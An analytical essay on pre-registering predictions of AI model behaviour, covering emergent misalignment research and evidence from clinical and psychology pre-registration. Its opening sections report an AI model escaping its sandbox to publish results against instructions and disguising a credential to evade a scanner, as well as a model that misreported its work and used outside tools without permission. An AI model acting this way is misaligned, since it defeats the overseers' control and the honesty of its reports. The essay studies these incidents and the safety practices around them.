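In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a case that the company's tests had missed. It involved an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods and that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

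In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted its results publicly. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

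OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Over the several weeks before it published its account, it saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

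This is close to the procedure that *Putting up Bumpers* recommends, and it worked in that OpenAI found the problem during limited internal use and corrected it. But the tests before that use had missed the problem. The harm was slight, yet OpenAI could not fully undo it, because other contestants had already seen the results and used them in their own entries. The same sequence would be much less acceptable if a model had published something dangerous.

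Deployment Simulation might well have missed the problem too. It relies on past traffic, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show it would cope with a sudden change in what models can do. A registration could have required a forecast for blocked tasks that last for hours, which might have led someone to notice that no test covered them. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, so it could also have asked how persistence would carry over to blocked tasks, but the need for that prediction is easier to see in hindsight.

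### The model that OpenAI did not release

Testing worked better with GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and more likely to continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

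OpenAI had called the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, a significant step forward in alignment and praised its ability to stay within its authorized scope. Anyone who extrapolated from that improvement would probably have expected the next model to be at least as good. OpenAI had planned a launch date, so it presumably expected the model to pass its tests. Testing the finished model showed that this expectation was wrong before the public could use the model, which makes the case a strong example for people who favor testing.

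The tests protected the public only because OpenAI acted on them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A regulator could make that decision instead, without requiring predictions, by setting a standard that finished models must meet.

### Sunk costs and unexplained surprises

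Supporters of early registration reply that a developer tests a finished model after paying to train it. By then the developer has a product to sell and perhaps a launch date, which gives it a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result generously. Its staff may also have been using the model for some time.

But developers can also test a model during training. The audits in *Putting up Bumpers* take place throughout fine-tuning, when the developer can still change course. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over hacking concerns. Later that month, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards,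 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had already paid for the model, so sunk costs do not always stop a company from abandoning one. Still, Zeff describes this as rare, and OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable. A company with no replacement on the way might have kept the model.

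The other complaint is that a test can reveal unexpected behavior without explaining it. If a developer does not know why GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest, it may make the same mistake with the next model. Anthropic's answer is to investigate each warning sign by reading training logs, testing versions of the model saved during training, and tracing the behavior to particular training data. The developer then retrains the model, and if the behavior goes away, the developer has some evidence that it found the cause. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because training that merely hides the symptom would produce the same result.

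A developer could learn more from each correction by writing down, before it retrains the model, what it expects the correction to do, including in situations the failed test did not cover. For example, if it thinks a badly designed reward taught the model to lie about finishing work, it could predict how much fixing the reward will reduce lying about search results. A correct prediction would support the developer's explanation, while a wrong one would suggest that it had corrected the behavior in the test without correcting the cause.

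Registering predictions would fit fairly easily into the bumpers approach. The essay expresses doubt that anyone can reliably predict whether an attempt at alignment will succeed, which is a strong reason not to make release depend on such predictions but a much weaker reason not to record them. Serious forecasts take researchers' time and may require experiments on smaller models, so they compete with tests for resources. Whether they deserve a large share depends on whether they are more accurate than simply assuming that the next model will behave like the last one.

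## How well changes in values and behavior can be predicted before training

The best-known attempt to forecast how training would change a model's values went badly. Before announcing emergent misalignment, the researchers who discovered it asked other experts to predict the experiment's result, without telling them that it had already produced a surprise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pre-registered survey failed to predict the result, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the responses showed it was highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knew of no theory that had implied it either.

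The survey was small, and it probably understates how well experts can predict fine-tuning results. Researchers rarely ask colleagues to guess a dull result, so surveys of this kind mostly cover surprises. An expert who could predict nine out of ten ordinary fine-tuning results might still fail every such survey. But warnings would be most useful for surprising results, and the experts in this survey gave no warning.

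Training has also surprised Anthropic, a frontier developer. It uses "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that a released model would refuse, to find out what its models could do without safeguards. Evans says that some of these models had malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended and did not notice while using them internally. In hindsight, it seems natural that training a model to help with bombs and break-ins would give it a somewhat bad disposition, and Anthropic's staff had good reason to think of this beforehand.

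### Why models learn the broad lesson

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn only to give bad medical advice, or it could learn to be harmful in general. The training examples are consistent with both. Soligo and colleagues studied why models tend to become harmful in general.

Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn only the narrow lesson if researchers add a penalty for changing its behavior in other areas. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on this work, describes models that give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally. Soligo and colleagues then compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the bad behavior spreads to other areas. The general solution fitted the training data better, survived small disturbances to the model better, and had more influence on the model's predictions about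 the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

Evans gives a less technical version of this explanation. A character who is malicious about Python code but kind and honest about everything else would be very odd, and such characters hardly appear in the text that models learn from, so it is easier for the model to adopt a character who is bad in many ways. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation yet.

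These accounts suggest that when a narrow and a broad lesson both fit the data, a developer could train a version of each with little compute and expect the real model to learn whichever fits more easily. But the developer would first have to think of the broad lesson. Soligo and colleagues already knew what it was when they made their comparison, whereas the surveyed experts did not expect insecure code to teach general malice.

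### How often the effect appears

Later work makes emergent misalignment look less universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in two open-source models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Copies of each model saved during fine-tuning showed that models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

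*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found less support for such remedies. It tested 29 training schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a developer who stops early also fits the training data less closely. Together they suggest that avoiding the effect usually means accepting a worse fit.

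Superficial features of the data matter as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of safe advice realigned the model, and it stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. A prediction of lasting realignment based on the first experiment would have relied on this difference in length.

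The measured misalignment rate also depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the original researchers had pre-registered and 20% on the eight questions they selected afterwards for showing interesting behavior.

The effect is real, and researchers have reproduced it in GPT-4o, the model that showed it most clearly, so none of this vindicates the experts in the survey. But "narrow bad data makes models broadly bad" is too crude to be a useful forecast, because the effect depends on the model's size, how long training lasts and what the data looks like. The dependence on size is especially difficult for developers. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, but a developer that trained only small models on insecure code might have concluded that the data was harmless.

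### Predicting where misalignment will appear

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that much of emergent misalignment is predictable from the base model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. Another model later scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

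After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always drew a more evil answer. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that draw evil answers from any model.

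The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise that someone predicting a single answer would face. They also reported the network layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after seeing the results, although many other layers worked too. The method predicts which prompts will bring out the most misalignment, but not how much there will be. When the researchers rewrote advice as computer code without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

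Li and colleagues also disagree with Soligo and colleagues about what models learn. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal representation of misalignment. Li and colleagues found the same convergence among datasets that share an advice format, but the representations learned from medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. Removing the insecure-code representation from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. If Li and colleagues are right, a developer cannot forecast the effects of new data from a general measure of "evil" and has to study the data itself. Both groups could register predictions for a harmful dataset whose format nobody has tried.

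### Guesses about a mouse in a maze

A small exercise from 2023 gives better evidence than emergent misalignment of how well individual forecasters do. A research team was studying a 3.5-million-parameter network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, and the mouse learned to reach it almost every time. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" were both consistent with this training. Before publishing its findings, the team invited other researchers to predict what the mouse would do when the cheese could be anywhere.

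Several forecasters correctly expected the mouse to head for the top right but to go for the cheese when it was near. In mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 69% of the time. Forecasters did worse on the details. Some expected a threshold distance beyond which the mouse would ignore the cheese, but the team found that its tendency to go for the cheese declined smoothly with distance. The mouse also sometimes settled away from both the cheese and the top-right corner, and the team itself had at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

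One forecaster estimated the probability that each of ten distances would affect the mouse's choice after controlling for the others. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the team's later statistical analysis, only three of the ten distances still had the expected effect after controlling for the others, and the evidence for one of them was weak. If those three count as true, the forecaster scores about 0.29, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

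But several of the distances measure nearly the same thing, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner square and to the region around that square, so a statistical analysis cannot easily separate them. Six of the ten helped predict the mouse's choice when considered one at a time. Counting those six as true gives the same forecasts a score of about 0.08, which is very good. The mouse's behavior is identical in both cases, so a forecaster's apparent skill can depend almost entirely on an analysis that nobody specified in advance.

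One team member had predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after controlling for path length. The first analysis supported this, but in another batch of 10,000 runs, the team's statistical model was no less accurate without straight-line distance. The exercise is only modest evidence about what people can predict before training, because it tested a network that already existed and at least one forecaster had talked to the team about its results.

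### Predicting one value from another

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict values before training. They reduced Anthropic's constitution to 66 values testable in a single episode, such as being honest and considerate toward third parties. They compared two training methods on only 49 of these values, because one method relied on public datasets that had too few examples of the rest. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each of the 49 values alone, then measured how the others changed.

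They did this with four base models, two from the Olmo family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from the Qwen family (8 and 30 billion). One method, direct preference optimization, relied on public datasets and trains the model on 4,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one that better fits the value. The other, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on answers that follow the value, written for thousands of synthetic prompts. The comparison covers 392 fine-tuned models.

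To test them, the researchers wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model judged how well each action fitted each value, which gave every model a score between 0 and 1 for every value. If a is the base model's score on value v₂, and a′ is its score after training on value v₁, the generalization score G is:

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

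G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's score for kindness from 0.6 to 0.8. The model had 0.4 left to gain and gained 0.2, so G is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the model has lost half of what it had, and G is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 also gives 0.5, so the same G can represent a large or a small change in behavior.

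#### Persona vectors and gradients

The researchers then tried to predict G from information available before training on the value. All their methods represent each value as a vector (a list of numbers) and predict that training on one value will strengthen another if their vectors are similar.

To make a **persona vector**, the researchers have the base model write some responses that support a value and some that oppose it. They average the model's activations for each kind of response and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction inside the model that roughly corresponds to following the value. They use the vector from the layer where adding it to the activations changes the model's behavior most.

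The **gradient** method uses the same pairs of responses. It calculates how the activations would have to shift for the model to prefer the supporting response, then averages these shifts over many pairs. The average estimates the direction in which training on the value would push the model. Neither method needs the data that the developer will use for training.

The best of these methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with G. A simpler method, which used a program to measure the similarity between written descriptions of the values, reached only 0.05. Two values that sound alike may therefore have quite different effects in training. However, people who had read the constitution carefully might have done better than the program.

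Predictions based on similarity could not have reached a correlation of 1. The similarity between honesty and kindness is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may improve kindness more than training on kindness improves honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this asymmetry limits the correlation to about 0.89.

A correlation of 0.45 is easier to judge as a success rate. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a method with that correlation will correctly pick which of two randomly chosen pairs of values has the higher G about 65% of the time. The description method would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and a method at the ceiling about 86%. So the best methods predict how values generalize better than chance, but they still get about a third of these comparisons wrong.

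#### From one value to a whole constitution

Most of this experiment does not cover training on many values at once, as a developer would. However, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. They called a set coherent if its persona vectors were similar. To test each trained model, they inserted a response that violated its values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on more coherent sets did so more often (a correlation of 0.43). Coherence measured from written descriptions did not reliably predict this. A developer could compare persona vectors before training to find values in a draft constitution that might conflict.

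The researchers also found that the pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could use the pattern from its previous model to begin forecasting before the next base model exists. But the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, well below the size at which *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code. It is therefore risky to assume that the pattern will stay the same in frontier models.

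Rank correlation also does not measure much of what a registration would need to predict. A method could rank every pair of values correctly without predicting whether a particular value will get stronger or weaker, or by how much. Rank correlation also cannot be used to compare a method with the simplest forecast, that training on one value will leave the others unchanged, because this forecast gives every pair the same G and therefore produces no ranking.

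Liu and colleagues cite other 2026 studies in which researchers tried to make good behavior generalize more widely by training models on documents describing desired principles, or on examples of a model following a written specification. A developer could learn from these studies what tends to work, but predicting how much it will work on the next model is a separate task.

### Asking the model

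Predicting a model's behavior would be much easier if a developer could ask the model how it will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using models from six companies and nine evaluations, including tests for flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a behavior under different conditions, then compared its predictions with what it did.

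When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the models themselves, the correlation was 0.28. The predictions appear to rest on a rough general picture of how AI assistants behave, and little on information specific to each model. Frontier models predicted their own behavior no better than smaller models did.

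The models also predicted less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve self-prediction by fine-tuning models on records of the models' own behavior. This improved predictions of the recorded behavior but also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

The average behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior better than any method that involved asking the model, with a correlation of 0.53. It was especially good at predicting which tasks a model would cheat on (0.89), but useless for one of the tests of whether agents follow a company's policies (−0.09), because models differ much more there. A developer that predicts its next model will cheat on the same tasks as other models may well be right, but that would be little evidence that it understands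 its own training. Blandfort and Pawar offer a convenient way to identify behaviors on which a correct forecast would be stronger evidence.

These models were predicting their present behavior. Predicting their behavior after further training is harder, but models may be able to learn to do it. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict how it would answer questions after fine-tuning on a given set of examples. When the examples contained various kinds of bad advice, its predictions were closer to the real results than those of a model that saw the same examples in its prompt but had not been trained to predict. The method failed with a half-billion-parameter model. The researchers could not test it on truly surprising generalization because they could not reproduce any in models small enough for the experiment.

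### Base models that keep changing

Forecasts made before pretraining face another difficulty. Wen, Wu and colleagues, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of open models saved at many points during pretraining. In one test, they gave the model arithmetic problems whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3, then one whose correct answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8.

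A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model got 81% of such problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none right at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% right at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks improved smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only those would have missed the swings. Averaging several nearby copies of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Emergent misalignment appears and disappears in a similar way. When the researchers fine-tuned different saved copies on insecure code, some generalized to broader misbehavior and others did not. In another experiment, they gave the same post-training to copies saved after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the earlier copy was much better at resisting attempts to push it into harmful answers. A developer that knew all its training data and methods in advance could therefore still predict the result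 incorrectly, because the result can depend on exactly when pretraining stops.

Wen and colleagues also tested the popular idea that simpler solutions generalize better, and found that it does not hold in general. This is a reason not to treat Soligo and colleagues' explanation as a universal rule. Ease of learning may explain why training on insecure code leads to broad misalignment, but it may not explain the effects of other kinds of training.

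The instability is a good reason to forecast values after pretraining, when the developer can test the base model it will use. Wen and colleagues' tests take little compute, and the team used them to choose the better of the two saved copies before any post-training. Larger models were more consistent, though they showed the same swings on harder tasks.

### Forecasts about other companies' models

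The studies above mostly use small models and artificial training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead made 11 forecasts about models that companies had not yet released.

The forecast that models trained for helpfulness will keep getting worse at holding back advice is fairly bold, because someone extending the recent trend would not expect a decline. Of the six most recent transitions between successive models that the researchers examined, only the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 showed a decline, of 2.44 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers think GPT-5 still has the ability but does not use it by default, because telling it to listen rather than solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points.

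Comparisons between released models can mislead, because the models differ in many ways at once and outsiders usually do not know which difference matters. Huang and colleagues once concluded from such a comparison that reasoning before answering made models worse at emotional support. They withdrew the claim after turning reasoning on and off within the same models and finding no such effect.

The scores come from language models acting as judges, which agree only weakly with people about what counts as good support. So a forecast could correctly predict the judges' scores but not what users would notice. The list won't show how accurate the researchers were until someone compares it with the models that companies went on to release.

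### Direction, rank, rate and new behavior

Developers can usually predict the direction of change for a value they train on directly. Liu and colleagues found that their fine-tuning consistently moved models toward the chosen value. Side effects are harder to predict. They cite one 2026 study in which training on a variety of beneficial values made models more sycophantic, and another in which training on specific good traits improved behavior across many tests. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations predicted well whether a problem would become more common, but it needs a finished model.

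Predictions of **rank** are the best supported of those made before training. Researchers can predict, much better than chance, which values will benefit most from training on another value and which prompts will draw the worst answers from a model trained on harmful data. They have shown this only in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Predicting a **rate** is much harder. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports two runs that fine-tuned the same 671-billion-parameter model on the same data and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Compared with training on secure code, training on insecure code lowered the model's alignment score by 3.1 points out of 10 in one run and 4.4 in the other, so even a forecaster with a perfect theory would have to give a wide range. The only success in predicting rates before training comes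 from the 4-billion-parameter model that learned to predict its own fine-tuning.

There is almost no evidence that anyone can predict **new behavior**, meaning behavior that nobody has yet seen result from that kind of training. The surveyed experts did not predict emergent misalignment, and Anthropic did not predict the malicious tendencies in its helpful-only models. Methods that compare known values or known prompts cannot help much, because someone first has to think of the behavior to measure.

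A regulator would care most about how often a model does something dangerous and whether it will do something nobody has thought of, but these are harder to predict than which values will strengthen or weaken. The evidence is too weak to justify a pass mark for such predictions. A developer could still register which values it expects to strengthen or weaken, how confident it is, and wide ranges for how often the model will behave in particular ways, because several of these forecasts would have a real chance of being both right and informative.

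## What science and safety engineering have learned from advance commitments

A developer could register sensible forecasts and then reword them, forget them or publish only the ones that came true. Other fields have some evidence on whether people behave differently when they have to write down their claims in advance. Medical researchers have registered trials in large numbers since about 2000, and psychologists have registered studies since the 2010s. Before building a plant, nuclear companies have to argue that it will be safe.

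### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the width of the arteries. If the researchers choose the main result afterwards, they have several chances to find a benefit by luck. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must name a trial's primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked.

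Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared results from before and after this change. They looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, and analyzed 55. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

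The secondary results are the best evidence that registration contributed to the fall. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for why later trials had fewer positive results. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective existing ones, which are harder to beat, is unlikely to explain the decline. Industry sponsorship should have produced more positive results. Three other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute became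 directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals also tightened their reporting standards around the same time.

The dates are also weaker evidence for the effect of registration than they first seem. According to the start years that Kaplan and Irvin list, 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law, and none of those 12 showed a benefit. Their researchers could not have used the registry before starting. They may still have registered before seeing the results, which would be early enough to prevent outcome switching, but a trial registered before publication could also have been registered after its results were known. Readers would likewise be unsure whether a developer that registered its predictions shortly before publishing a system card had already seen the results.

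Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot establish what caused the fall from 57% to 8%. Registration probably accounts for some of it, but nobody can tell from these trials how much.

### Switched outcomes and the journals that allowed them

A registry entry can expose a switched outcome only if someone compares it with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the two for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed guidelines that let researchers change their outcomes after a trial begins if they disclose and explain the change.

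Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke these guidelines. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, but took 150 days on average. Some editors did not seem to accept the rule they had endorsed. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

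Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge whether researchers had switched outcomes deliberately or whether the changes altered any trial's conclusion. Many changes were probably harmless. In the *New England Journal*, researchers correctly reported 96% of their primary outcomes, so its editors had some reason to think the worst kind of switching was rare there. But a 2015 review of earlier research included eight studies that had examined how switching affected statistical significance, and switching favored significant results in half of the trials.

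So researchers still departed from their registered plans, even in journals that had promised to enforce them, but registration let outsiders find the departures with one to seven hours of work per trial.

### Two kinds of registration in psychology

Psychologists who preregister a study usually look for a journal only after running it. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan first and commits to publishing the study whatever the result.

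*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists are very unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so ordinary articles almost certainly give a distorted picture.

It is less certain how much of the gap comes from writing the hypothesis down. Registered reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results and let reviewers improve the study before it starts. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as when they recheck someone else's surprising finding. The format does not seem to make research duller, though. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in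 which 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary articles and no less novel or creative.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched each of 193 preregistered studies with a similar study from the same year that was not preregistered. It left out registered reports to isolate ordinary preregistration. The researchers expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but found almost no difference, with 69% positive in that group and 68% in the other.

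Their method may have hidden a difference. For the preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly every result, including many minor ones, which probably lowered that group's share of positive results. Two earlier comparisons that combined both kinds of registration found gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points.

Van den Akker and colleagues found that the typical preregistered study had 216 participants, compared with 116 for the typical study that wasn't preregistered. Researchers who preregistered were also more than twice as likely to have calculated how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). Having to write a plan may have made them plan more carefully. But careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister, and the preregistered studies had all earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistering.

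Sports science shows a similar pattern. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 articles from 2024. Among those with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of preregistered studies and 56.7% of the rest. However, only 41 of the 134 preregistered studies with a hypothesis tested the one they had registered. The other 93 had registered either no hypothesis or a different one.

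| Comparison | Positive results with registration | Positive results without registration | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | 8% | 57% | Medical care and trial management changed too |
| Registered reports in psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% | Journals had agreed to publish any result |
| Ordinary pre-registration in psychology (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% | Different ways of counting results in the two groups |
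| Ordinary pre-registration in sports science (Bennett and colleagues) | 45.5% | 56.7% | Most registrations lacked the published hypothesis |

The two largest gaps appear in the heart trials, whose funder insisted on registration, and in the registered reports, which a journal had promised to publish. Where researchers only filed a plan, without such a requirement or promise, the gap was small or absent. A developer that registers its own predictions and publishes its own results would be in the same position as those researchers.

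### Plans that researchers did not follow

Researchers often depart from their pre-registered plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Researchers followed the plan completely in two studies and disclosed every change in a third. In each of the other 24, they made at least one change that they did not fully disclose.

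Some changes were trivial. One team mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80, and disclosed it. But the most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), which are two of the easiest places to influence a result. Claesen and colleagues could not check another 11 plans, because they could not identify the final version or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis.

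These were early adopters, but a more recent check of studies that record the brain's electrical activity does not suggest that researchers have improved with practice. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a team led by the psychologist Peter Clayson found 385 registered studies, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of those papers fully followed their plans. Clayson does not suspect fraud and thinks that busy researchers give small changes a low priority. Some of the 293 studies without a paper may be unfinished, but the registry shows that they exist.

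A vague plan offers little protection, even if researchers follow it. FORRT cites evidence that pre-registration without an analysis plan does nothing to prevent p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result).

### The critics of pre-registration

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only if it closely reflects a theory. If the link between theory and test is weak, fixing the test in advance does not strengthen it. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

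Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, defend this view against a supporter of pre-registration. They say that an explanation can be good even if someone thought of it after seeing the data, because it usually implies other things that researchers can check. They also point out that, before registration, a researcher's favorite theory has already influenced which question they chose and how they designed the study. In their view, pre-registration guards against only one narrow kind of bias.

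*The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a blog post, quotes a blunter version of the objection. Without a theory that predicts the result, a researcher can register only guesses, and it is unclear what a correct guess would prove. The post's example is a preregistered study of whether encountering inequality makes people less willing to support redistribution. The effect went in the opposite direction from the prediction and could easily have been noise.

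This objection applies only partly to AI developers. Psychologists usually register a hypothesis to make a test of their theory more trustworthy, so a lucky guess is of little use to them. But if a developer guessed correctly, model after model, how often its next model would deceive users, those guesses would be useful even without a theory behind them. Still, the critics are right that such guesses could fail as soon as the developer changed training in a way it had not tried before.

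Donkin and Szollosi's defense of explaining results after they are known is also reasonable, and it is compatible with registration. A developer that explains a surprising result can register what the explanation implies for its next model.

### A retracted success story

Supporters of pre-registration once seemed to have strong evidence that it leads to reliable findings. In "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of their replications had succeeded, and credited practices such as pre-registration, large samples and openness about methods. By comparison, "Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences" reports successful replications for 49% of 164 papers from 2009 to 2018.

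The study could not show that these practices caused the high rate. Critics quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) pointed out that it was observational, so it gave no direct evidence of what would have happened without the practices. More embarrassingly, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, although the paper said they had.

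The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, quotes the journal's reasons in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). They include misstating what the study was designed to test, choosing outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data", and reporting the data incompletely. Hullman adds that the paper was inconsistent about which set of findings it was counting.

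*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024) reports that the project was originally registered as a test of whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies. The project's researchers found no support for this idea, put most of those results in a supplement and wrote the paper about replication instead.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence for pre-registration, but it does not show that pre-registration fails or that the replications were wrong. It also shows how much a registration depends on its readers. Some of the best-known advocates of pre-registration helped write the paper, and reviewers had raised some of the problems, yet the journal published it anyway. Because the original plan was still public, critics could later prove that the aim had changed.

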